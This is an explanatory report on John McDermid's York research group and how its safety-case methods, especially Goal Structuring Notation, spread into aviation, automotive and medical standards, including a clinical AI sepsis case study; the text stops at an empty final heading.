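# John McDermid's influence on safety assurance through his York students and colleagues

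## Who learned safety engineering from McDermid at York?

John McDermid has been Professor of Software Engineering at the University of York since 1987. He works on safety assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough. He set up York's High Integrity Systems Engineering (HISE) research group. Four people who trained there, Tim Kelly, Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and Rob Alexander, later developed methods of arguing for a system's safety that engineers now use in aircraft, cars and hospitals. Hawkins names McDermid as his supervisor. The other three's links to McDermid are looser or harder to document, so it is difficult to judge how much of York's influence is his.

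### Safety-critical systems and hazards

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include railway signalling, reactor protection and the software inside them. Hawkins (2006), in his York doctoral thesis, *Using Safety Contracts in the Development of Safety Critical Object-Oriented Systems*, uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to show that a small fault can cause such a failure. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, including a routine that converted a 64-bit number describing the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit one. They had established that the number could never grow too large to fit on Ariane 4, so they wrote no code to handle that error. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the number did not fit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after take-off. It had no crew, but the loss came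 to about half a billion dollars.

Hawkins also explains why testing alone cannot eliminate such faults. A program with just four 16-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of input values, about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Confidence in the program therefore has to come from other evidence, usually a mixture of analysis, partial testing and reasoning about the design.

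That reasoning starts from hazards. A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to an accident. In *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, a set of lecture slides, Kelly uses the example of the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. By his rough reconstruction, the aircraft was 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, travelling at 170 knots with no braking. Braking began about 12 seconds later, with 1,100 metres left, and the aircraft was still doing 70 knots when the runway ended. Kelly defines the hazard as an airframe travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. He treats the tailwind, the standing water and the earth wall as part of the environment. On a longer, drier runway the same hazard might have hurt nobody. The distinction is useful because designers can do something about the brakes but not the wind.

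### From rules to safety cases

Regulators used to deal with hazards mainly by prescribing rules. A code might set the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, and an inspector would check that the designer had complied. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) describes a marked shift in Europe from this approach to requiring developers and operators to argue that their systems are acceptably safe.

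Accidents drove much of the shift in Britain. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, picks out three: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, which killed 167 people, and the Clapham Junction rail crash of December 1988, which killed 35. These industries already had safety standards, but in Kelly's view they had not looked systematically at safety as a whole and lacked a way to communicate it to a regulator.

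Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, trace the explicit practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then consolidated the law on licensing reactor sites, and site licence conditions today require the operator to produce safety cases. Offshore oil adopted the same approach through regulations in 1992, after Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended it, and the railways followed in 1994. Habli and his co-authors place York's contribution in the 1990s, when Kelly and McDermid, and separately Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard, worked out the concepts behind this existing practice.

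A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Older definitions were looser. Kelly compares an early Ministry of Defence definition, which described a set of safety documentation, with a later one from Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". In the later definition, the argument is central and the documents support it. Engineers often give the regulator a safety case report, which is only a summary of the case and a guide to the supporting material.

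Kelly's slides also use a fault tree to show what goes wrong when the argument is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. This one gives the chance that an aircraft loses all its wheel brakes without warning as 5 in 10 million for a five-hour flight. Most of the figures used to reach that number are labelled "budgeted", meaning that designers allotted them as targets, and only one comes from historical data. Without an argument, readers can't tell whether the tree is a design goal or a finding, or why they should believe the targets.

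Arguments have other advantages over rule-books. Developers know more about their product than the regulator does, and the reasoning behind an old rule may be lost, so nobody can tell whether it still applies to a new design. But the regulator must now judge an argument written by the company that wants approval, which is harder than checking a wall's thickness. Industry has widely accepted this drawback. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, finds safety cases across rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence work.

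### McDermid and his research group

McDermid came to safety engineering as a software engineer. In an interview for the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), he says he first worked on safety about forty years ago, when he ran static analysis (examining code without executing it) on a 5,000-line program. Around the same time, he investigated the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device.

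McDermid's group had standing ties to Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. Rolls-Royce backed a University Technology Centre in systems and software engineering inside York's computer science department. Kelly and McDermid (1998) gave that centre as their address in *Safety Case Patterns*, and Kelly later served as its deputy director. BAE Systems worked with York through the Dependable Computing Systems Centre (DCSC), where Hawkins, as a doctoral student, dealt with engineers from BAE and the missile maker MBDA.

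In January 2018 McDermid became director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a £12 million programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, supported by a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It ran until 2024. He also directs its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), a £10 million partnership between the foundation and the university. According to the University of York's *Our team* page, his work on AI-controlled systems goes back to the early 2000s, with neural networks for Rolls-Royce engine control and adaptive flight control for NASA. The page also credits him with around 40 doctoral students and almost 500 papers and books.

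He has also spent decades advising the people who buy and regulate such systems. The University of York's *Professor John McDermid* profile lists the Ministry of Defence, Siemens and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those he has advised, and dates his appointment as a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to October 2019. He advised the Department for Transport and the Law Commission on self-driving vehicles, and was a senior adviser on the international scientific report on advanced AI for the 2024 summit in Korea. In June 2026 he joined the Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council, as the university announced in *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026). The council gives the department independent scientific advice and challenge but does not write the rules.

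When asked in the 2025 interview about his role inside the centre, McDermid talked about helping colleagues and research students become independent, and added that the best ideas often come "bottom-up" from people immersed in the details. Publication lists give that some support. The University of York's *Richard Hawkins* page lists two papers from 2013, a comparison of safety cases with prescriptive certification by Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid, and a paper on the principles of software safety by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly without McDermid.

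### Who supervised whom

| Person | York doctorate | Year | Supervisor | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Kelly | *Arguing Safety*, on building and managing safety cases | 1998 | Probably McDermid; unconfirmed | Professor at York until 2019 |
| Richard Hawkins | Safety contracts for object-oriented software | 2006 | McDermid, named in the thesis | Safety-case researcher at the CfAA |
| Rob Alexander | Hazard analysis for systems of systems | 2007 | Possibly Kelly; unconfirmed | Senior Lecturer at York |
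| Ibrahim Habli | Model-based assurance of safety-critical product lines | 2009 | Possibly Kelly; unconfirmed | Professor at York; research director of the CfAA |

Only the Hawkins row is certain. No thesis acknowledgement or repository record has turned up that settles the other three.

The evidence that McDermid supervised Kelly is still strong. Kelly arrived as a research student in 1994, according to the University of York's *COM04 The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of research impact written for a national assessment of universities. By September 1995 he had written a paper with McDermid and a third York researcher, Wilson. *Safety Case Development* examined how and why engineers build safety cases, at a time when the cases were becoming larger and more expensive. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Library*, a reading list kept by a British professional society, has six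 papers from 1995 to 1999 with both Kelly and McDermid among the authors. Kelly's thesis from those years provided the method for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), York's diagram notation for safety arguments. Six joint papers in five years on the thesis topic is a lot, even for a professor who leads a group and signs papers with other people's students.

The evidence on who supervised Alexander and Habli is weaker, and it points to Kelly. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly published *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (2006) on Alexander's subject while he was still a doctoral student, but Kazakov could have supervised him as easily as Kelly. (The university's staff page dates his doctorate to 2008, which may be the year it was awarded.) *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines* (Habli and Kelly, 2010)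 took up the topic of Habli's thesis a year after he finished it. If Kelly supervised both, they are McDermid's students only indirectly, through Kelly, and McDermid contributed to their training mainly by running the group where it took place.

Mark Nicholson and Simon Burton are best counted as McDermid's colleagues. Nicholson, Reader in System Safety Engineering, teaches the subject and has helped write industrial standards, including one for developing civil aircraft. Burton earned his York doctorate around 2001 while a research associate in the HISE group. Rolls-Royce paid for his post, and according to a research-network proposal hosted by BCS, the British computing society, he was part of software-testing work that John Clark led. He then spent decades in industry and applied research, at DaimlerChrysler, Bosch and a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, before returning to York as Chair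 of Systems Safety. He also led work on an international standard for AI in road vehicles.

Formal supervision is a poor measure of how these people learned from each other, because a doctoral student in that group had several teachers. In his thesis, Hawkins thanks McDermid for four years of patience and encouragement, and thirteen York colleagues by name, including Kelly, Alexander and Nicholson. McDermid co-wrote four of the five earlier papers on which the thesis draws. Hawkins, Kelly and McDermid also wrote another paper, from 2003, with Simon Bates and Iain Bate, two more of the thirteen.

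### How the methods left York

People carried ideas between York and industry. Hawkins worked as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. Kelly had come from industry. He told the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2020) that he started in 1991 as a sponsored student at a Rolls-Royce centre in Derby, where software for aero-engine controllers drew him into safety.

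Jane Fenn has worked with York researchers over almost two decades. In 2006, Hawkins singled her out among the BAE and MBDA staff who had helped him. She, Kelly and Siyuan Ji later supervised Johnson's (2021) York thesis on safety and cyber security. The University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group* page lists her as a research student, and in 2025 she published with Hawkins and Nicholson on safety cases for systems in operation. Members of the group have also continued to supervise students jointly. Habli and McDermid supervised Monkhouse (2023), whose thesis concerns drivers who share control with an automated car.

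Teaching reached far more people than doctoral research did. York has run an MSc in Safety Critical Systems Engineering since 1995, and Kelly taught academic and industrial courses from that year. According to the University of York's *Prof Ibrahim Habli* page, Habli led a Rolls-Royce-funded MSc in gas turbine control from 2010 to 2012 and a Jaguar Land Rover-funded automotive version of the safety MSc from 2016 to 2018.

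The best figures are in the University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, its submission to the 2021 round of the same national assessment. Between 2013 and 2020 the safety teaching team taught 666 people from 111 organisations in 12 countries. It also trained 300 staff in-house at NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, and 100 at Jaguar Land Rover. Universities write these submissions to earn funding, so their larger claims about influence need outside support, but a head count is hard to inflate by much. The figures don't show how many of the 666 wrote better safety cases when they returned to work.

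Others learned safety engineering through research contracts with York. The same submission lists 11 major projects with 27 industrial partners, worth about £24.2 million in total, and mentions doctoral students whom BAE Systems helped fund. A company that funds a student sees the method early and has a say in which problems the student works on. This probably helps explain why so much of York's research starts with an aircraft or an engine.

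Regulators seem to have learned York's ideas mostly through advice and short courses, since there is little evidence that York graduates have taken jobs with them. The university reports working with the Military Aviation Authority, the HSE and two healthcare regulators. Nicholson has presented courses on autonomous systems and machine learning to the agencies that certify vehicles and oversee shipping.

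All these people could keep meeting through the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Kelly was its director before 2020. In February 2020 its steering group included Nicholson, Fenn, Johnson and Brian Jepson, another industry engineer Hawkins had thanked, while Alexander led its working group on autonomous systems. Groups like these write guidance that reaches practising engineers who never studied at York.

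## How does Goal Structuring Notation work, and how did it enter standards?

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the York method that has spread furthest. Its diagrams let a reader trace each claim in a safety argument to the evidence for it. York researchers began developing it in the early 1990s, and standards for cars and air traffic control now refer to it. There is good evidence that engineers use GSN, but very little on whether it makes systems safer.

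### Where the notation came from

Kelly shows the problem with a passage from a real industrial safety case. In two sentences it refers to section 3.4 of one document and to hazard 17 in section 5.7 of another. It then mentions that "operating limits will need to be introduced" while engineers gather more data. Even a careful reader would struggle to identify the writer's claim.

York researchers first tried applying the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s model of everyday argument directly to industrial safety cases, in a publicly funded project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager). In Toulmin's model, data support a claim, a warrant explains why they support it, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier indicates how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal gives the exceptions. According to the University of York's 2014 impact submission, *The Goal Structuring Notation*, industrial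 users turned out to need a way to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction.

The York researchers drew on requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do. Methods in that field, such as KAOS, break a broad goal into smaller, more specific ones. The researchers broke down safety claims in the same way and at first called the results "goal hierarchies". Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other partners in a follow-up project, ASAM-II, tried these hierarchies in pilot studies.

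McDermid published a paper on the ASAM work in 1994, and Wilson and colleagues proposed a goal-based notation a year later. These early papers did not define the notation fully, and industrial users applied it inconsistently. Kelly's 1998 thesis gave the symbols a clear meaning and added a step-by-step method, which turned the idea into something engineers outside York could learn. By September 2013, Google Scholar listed 325 citations of the thesis and 49 of McDermid's 1994 paper.

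### The symbols

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now publishes the official definition. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six core elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
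| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that readers need to interpret a claim or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not developed that part of the argument. SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish that it is true.

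The main rival to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Adelard published in a 1998 manual. CAE also builds on Toulmin but uses fewer kinds of element than GSN. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) sees little difference in principle. Its guidance page *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, which also link claims to evidence through arguments, as a simplified version of GSN.

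### A worked example

Hawkins illustrates his thesis with a hypothetical stores management system for an aircraft. A store is anything removable that hangs from the wing or underside, such as a weapon or a fuel tank. The software keeps an inventory of the stores and releases them when the pilot commands it. Hawkins lists five hazards, including the release of the wrong store, and analyses one in detail: the release of a store while the aircraft is on the ground. His analysis and his argument templates together supply the material for Kelly's six steps:

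1. Identify the goal. Here it is that the stores software is acceptably safe.
2. Define the basis for the goal. The author attaches a description of the system and the criteria for "acceptably safe" as context.
3. Identify a strategy. The author will argue over each known hazard in turn.
4. Define the basis for the strategy. The hazard log, the project's list of known hazards, becomes context. That the log is complete and correct becomes an assumption. The author could add a justification for arguing hazard by hazard.
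5. Elaborate the strategy. The author writes a new goal for each hazard, such as "the software's contribution to release on the ground is acceptable", and goes back to step 1 with each.
6. Identify the solution. When a goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly, the author cites the evidence and stops.

The goal about release on the ground is still too broad for step 6, so the author repeats the earlier steps. Hawkins finds three failures that could cause the hazard, of which only the last is a software failure: an actuator could release the store without a command, a sensor could fail to detect that the aircraft is on the ground, or the software could fail to block a release that the pilot has commanded.

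Hawkins uses a fault tree to trace that failure to a signal called "weight on wheels", which is true when the aircraft is on the ground. Before a release, the software object that represents the store calls a routine, checkWOW(), to get the signal from the stores manager. The software can release the store on the ground if it has the wrong value for the signal or ignores the correct one.

Hawkins examines the call using SHARD, a technique in which analysts apply guide words such as "omission" and "value" to an interaction and work out what each deviation would cause. Three of the four deviations in his table for checkWOW() are dangerous: the store never makes the call, no answer comes back, or the answer is wrong. The fourth, an unnecessary extra call, is harmless. He therefore requires that the store make the check and receive an answer, that it release only if the answer is "false", and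 that the release finish within 50 milliseconds. If any of these conditions fails, the store stays on the aircraft.

The finished branch looks like this, with context and assumptions left out:

```
Goal: The stores software is acceptably safe
  Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the log
    Goal: Its contribution to release on the ground is acceptable
      Strategy: Argue over each software failure behind the hazard
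        Goal: The software will not fail to block a release on the ground
          Strategy: Argue over the interactions between objects
            Goal: The safety requirements on checkWOW() are sufficient
              Solution: SHARD table for checkWOW()
```

This branch supports only the claim that engineers have set the right requirements. Another branch needs evidence that the finished code meets them. Hawkins leaves a placeholder for that evidence because choosing how to verify the code was outside the scope of his thesis.

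If the evidence falls short of the claim above it, SCSC tells authors to look for more and, if they find none, to weaken the claim. They must then work back up the diagram and check every claim that depended on it. If they do this honestly, they may have to weaken claims all the way to the top.

### Patterns, modules, maintenance and confidence

Kelly and McDermid extended GSN in 1997 with argument patterns, which they adapted from reusable designs in software engineering. A pattern is a goal structure with blanks such as "{System}" and symbols for repetition and choice. Rob Weaver wrote one with McDermid and Kelly in which the person writing the safety argument must classify each dangerous software failure as an omission, an unwanted action, an early action, a late action or a wrong value. That person can then look for the causes and evidence specific to that type. In *Safety Cases*, Habli,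 Alexander and Hawkins say they found very few reports of patterns being reused, although reuse ought to save work. They think this is mainly because few engineers publish their experiences.

In 2000 QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked York for a way to divide up the safety cases of modular avionics, and Iain Bate and Kelly worked on the solution. Each module contains one part of the argument and can rely on a goal that another module supports, called an "away goal". The choice of module boundaries affects how far a change spreads. Hawkins gives each class of software object its own module but puts all interactions between classes into one separate module, so adding a class requires a new module and changes mainly to the shared one. He first considers having each class's module cover its interactions too, but adding a class could then affect the modules of all the classes it interacts with.

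The arrows also help engineers maintain a safety case after a change. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid complain that engineers often assess the effect of a change informally and subjectively, partly because conventional safety cases leave assumptions implicit. With GSN, engineers can follow the links from the changed item to the claims that depend on it. Hawkins changes the stores system by adding a routine that deletes a released store from the inventory. Using SHARD, Hawkins finds three ways the routine could contribute to an unbalanced load. The routine must also fit within the existing 50-millisecond limit, so the other operations in the release get tighter deadlines. The rest of the original analysis still holds.

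The stores argument relies on the SHARD table, so readers need reasons to trust the table. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed putting such reasons in a separate confidence argument. They had seen authors mix claims about the system with claims about test procedures and tools, and add material "just in case", until the main argument was hard to find. Under their scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts. An assurance claim point, drawn as a black rectangle on an arrow, links that step, context or piece of evidence to the reasons for trusting it. The confidence argument must give grounds for belief, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge and explain why they are tolerable. Two of the paper's four authors, John Knight and Patrick Graydon, worked at the University of Virginia, so York did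 not develop this extension alone.

### How widely engineers use it

According to Kelly, GSN's applications by 2003 included the Eurofighter's avionics, the Hawk aircraft, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls, submarine propulsion and London's Jubilee Line extension. Official documents confirm its use on military aircraft. *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains the notation so that readers can follow the next two annexes.

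The University of York reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, required GSN arguments in safety case reports under its 2006 manual. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires a safety case but only mentions GSN as a suitable technique, citing Kelly's thesis. York also helped lead the writing of two standards for the Object Management Group, an international software standards body, alongside Lockheed Martin, MITRE and the US standards agency NIST. These standards, published in 2010 and 2013, define a common structure for assurance cases (safety cases extended to other properties, such as security) and show how GSN fits it.

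GSN had no agreed standard until November 2011, when a group of users published the first version. The second, in January 2018, added clarifications and minor corrections. The third, in May 2021, developed the modular notation and added assurance claim points and symbols for counter-arguments. It credits 29 people and 20 organisations, including Adelard, Thales and the MOD. Kelly, Habli, Hawkins and Fenn are among the 29, but McDermid is not. SCSC says the group that maintains the standard includes practitioners, academics and tool vendors.

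York reported in its 2014 submission that Adelard had licensed its ASCE software to 3,000 users, most of whom used it for GSN, and that Adelard reported GSN-based safety cases for 75% of UK military aircraft. The aircraft figure is second-hand, and Adelard had software to sell, but Adelard also invented its own notation, CAE, so it had little reason to exaggerate the success of York's in particular.

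Both figures are more than a decade old, and nobody appears to have published a newer count. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments but gives no number. The best independent support is the MOD guidance, which recommends developing GSN or claim-tree diagrams early in a project. It also says that safety cases built in other ways are not necessarily inferior, so GSN is accepted but not required in British defence.

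### Nimrod and the critics

The most damaging criticism of British safety cases followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe and that all 14 people on board died. In his official review of 2009, he called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that proper skill and care in preparing it would have saved the aircraft.

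The review called GSN a useful way to present a complex argument but criticised oversized charts. York's 2014 submission quotes only the praise. Haddon-Cave also found little practical guidance on how to construct a safety case, eleven years after Kelly's thesis set out six steps for it. Either the method had not reached enough of the people who needed it, or it did not answer their questions. Hawkins and colleagues cited the review when they proposed separate confidence arguments, which should make the charts smaller.

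Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases themselves. She argues that they invite confirmation bias because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. This objection applies to GSN because an author who works from the top down writes the conclusion first. The MOD similarly warns that a poorly applied diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", since reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing than to check what is there.

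York's researchers have accepted much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In 2014 McDermid, Andrew Rae, Alexander and Nicholson described a similar problem, which they called "probative blindness", where safety work reassures people without giving them new information about the system. This could happen, for example, if nobody would have acted on a hazard analysis whatever it found.

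Hawkins's 2025 guide, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, offers the fullest reply to Leveson. He argues that engineers need a better process rather than another notation. After each round of Kelly's steps, authors must look for serious challenges to what they have just written. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason to doubt that its support is enough. Authors can then rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, or arrange checks on the system in use.

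His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials shows that the log is incomplete, so the developers add the missing hazard. They also keep the challenge in the diagram for later readers. This is a sensible improvement, and it would have exposed the assumption about a complete hazard log in the stores example. But the people who write the argument also challenge it, so they may miss the same things twice. The method therefore relies heavily on the independent review that Hawkins requires later in the process.

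Kelly wrote in 2003 that companies using GSN understood their arguments better and reached agreement faster, but he gave no measurements. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor, partly for lack of controlled studies. They cite no controlled trial of whether GSN improves understanding or safety, and they warn of a "crisis of legitimacy" if better evidence does not appear. The main earlier review, by David Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews.

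They outline a study that could provide such evidence. It would compare a GSN safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that the usual aviation software standard requires. It would test whether engineers understood the software's hazards better, then count safety events over five years of operation. They also suggest that a more rigorous argument might add very little for a conventional wheel-braking system but help with an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself. This fits the "McDermid Square", a diagram in a 2007 defence standard that calls for more argument and evidence as the problem and its solution become less familiar.

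Such a study would be expensive, and few managers would pay to do the same safety work twice, so the authors recommend observing real projects as a more practical first step. They add that a case study used only as an illustration can explain a method but has "no external validity". By that standard, the insulin pump example in Hawkins's 2025 guide shows how his new process works but not whether it improves safety.

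## How did York's safety cases reach medical devices and hospitals?

Health authorities in the United States and England now ask for safety cases, but none appears to require a method developed at York. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites York's research in its guidance on infusion pumps, and England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried York's method for machine learning with two manufacturers. York researchers have argued that doctors may take the blame for bad advice from AI, and a doctors' organisation now uses that argument to lobby for a change in the law.

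### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In April 2010, after many reports of faults and injuries, the FDA announced it was moving towards new requirements for pump makers and, in draft guidance, asked them to submit a safety case, which it calls a safety assurance case. According to the University of York, the draft cited Kelly's thesis.

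The FDA had other sources for the idea besides York. *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011) shows that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had worked with the agency on a medical device project before the draft appeared. The FDA's final guidance of December 2014 recommends seven works on safety cases. Four have York authors: Kelly's thesis, his paper on reviewing arguments, his paper with McDermid on argument patterns, and the 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues on confidence arguments. The others include a Carnegie Mellon report and Britain's Defence Standard 00-56.

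Most new pumps reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA recommends that makers present this information as a safety case. The case should state who will use the pump and in what conditions, then argue that the maker has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivering the drug wrongly, delivering the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as burns or electric shock.

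A pump can deliver a drug wrongly by letting it flow uncontrolled into the patient. The FDA lists three possible causes: broken valves, a pump placed much higher than the point where the drug enters the body, and a damaged line that lets gravity drive the flow. The maker must look for further causes in its own design. It then provides at least one control for each hazardous situation and tests that the controls work in the finished pump. The FDA wants a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and its reviewers compare the maker's claims with reports from pumps already in use.

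That separate argument closely resembles the one Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed. The FDA cites their paper but attributes its recommendation to its own experience of reviewing safety cases. It also divides a safety case into claim, argument and evidence, the terms of Adelard's rival notation, and lets manufacturers choose their own format. The guidance is therefore better evidence that safety cases spread to medicine than that GSN spread there.

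Manufacturers struggled at first. Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (August 2010) reported that an FDA official considered the early submissions inadequate. The FDA still kept safety cases in the final version of its guidance. It seemed to relax its expectation that manufacturers would always run clinical studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014).

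The 2014 guidance still applies, but it is a recommendation, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. In June 2023, the FDA replaced the software guidance that went with it. Under the new version, pump makers should generally provide the more demanding of two levels of software documentation.

### England's clinical-safety standards

York researchers also looked at whether hospitals themselves should write safety cases. In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of how other industries used safety cases and what healthcare would need to adopt them. Habli worked on the review with Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment, tasks and organisations) who later joined York. In a 2016 paper, Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues concluded that hospitals would do better to use safety cases to set out their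 risks than to prove to a regulator that they were safe enough. In 2015 Habli began an industrial fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which he used to work with the NHS on the safety of digital systems.

By then England already had two standards for the safety of health software, both dating from 2009. NHS England does not mention York in its account of them, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires hospitals, GP practices and other care providers to assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the software.

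According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier demonstrates compliance with DCB0129 through a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log. The log must track each hazard from discovery to monitoring. The care provider then uses these documents in its own risk assessment. This second assessment makes sense because a manufacturer cannot know how every ward will use its product.

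The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England's review explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" them, although its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the standards are "legally required". Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, in force from July 2025, and in February 2026 ministers gained the power to extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

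Those versions will probably cover AI more fully. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified gaps in the standards, including in their coverage of AI. The groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements but thought the current compliance checks were too weak. The public consultation that followed has closed.

York contributed most clearly by training staff at NHS Digital, which was then responsible for the standards. There is no good evidence that York researchers wrote either standard or that the NHS requires GSN.

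### From a hazard to a changed model

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied York's approach to clinical AI in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*. McDermid and Habli were among the co-authors. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors often treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The researchers studied a model that recommended doses. It used reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns which choices tend to lead to good outcomes, in this case from the records of past patients. They worked from the hospital ward back to the model:

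1. Describe the workflow. The researchers mapped how clinicians would treat a patient with the model's help.
2. Identify the hazard. They concentrated on a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians normally raise or lower the dose gradually.
3. Find the cause. Some earlier models chose a dose from the patient's current condition alone, so they had no reason to keep it close to the previous dose.
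4. Set a safety requirement. The model must not recommend sudden, major changes.
5. Change the model. The researchers redesigned it to favour gradual changes.
6. Gather evidence. They tested whether the new model met the requirement and put the results into a safety case.

The study's strength is that a clinical concern led to a change in the software rather than a warning in the manual. But the detailed evidence covers only one hazard, and smoother recommendations on old records do not show that patients would do better. A patient who deteriorates quickly may also need a large change in dose, so a rule against sudden changes could itself be hazardous.

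Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) extended the work to four hazardous scenarios using the "AI Clinician", a sepsis model from Imperial College London. On past records, the model recommended fewer hazardous treatments than human doctors in three of the scenarios, with no statistically significant difference in the fourth. York's AAIP supported a project on the same system. Preston, Sujan and Habli write in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025) that the project helped to establish general regulatory requirements for such tools. Both studies were done before doctors began using language models to take notes.

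### Why a hospital is harder than an aircraft

A hospital buys equipment from many companies and each ward fits it into its own routine, whereas an aircraft maker designs the cockpit as a whole and pilots train to use it in a standard way. Hospital staff can prevent accidents by noticing a bad recommendation, but they can also cause them by misreading a screen or ignoring an alarm that sounds too often. The FDA recognises this by counting the user, the patient and the surroundings as parts of the infusion pump system.

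Sujan's main contribution at York has been to push safety assurance towards this wider system. Preston and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where automation could take nurses away from the bedside and change how they interact with patients. Testing the software alone would not reveal these effects. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) make a similar case to clinicians in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* and encourage them to ask about more than the technology.

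York's own projects often fell short of this standard. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects that the AAIP had supported, seven of them in health and social care, and found that only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. That project prepared an AI tool, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The researchers observed and interviewed people to study the people, their tasks, their tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and the world outside, and used their findings to recommend how the service should use the tool.

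The figure of one in 22 may be too harsh. The same review says one medication project focused on the clinical system instead of the technology, and some others were early technical research with no real workplace to study. A more serious objection is that the authors judged after the fact where a human-centred approach would have helped, without comparing projects that used one with projects that did not. It is therefore unclear how many hazards the extra interviews and observation would uncover, or at what cost.

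### Who takes the blame

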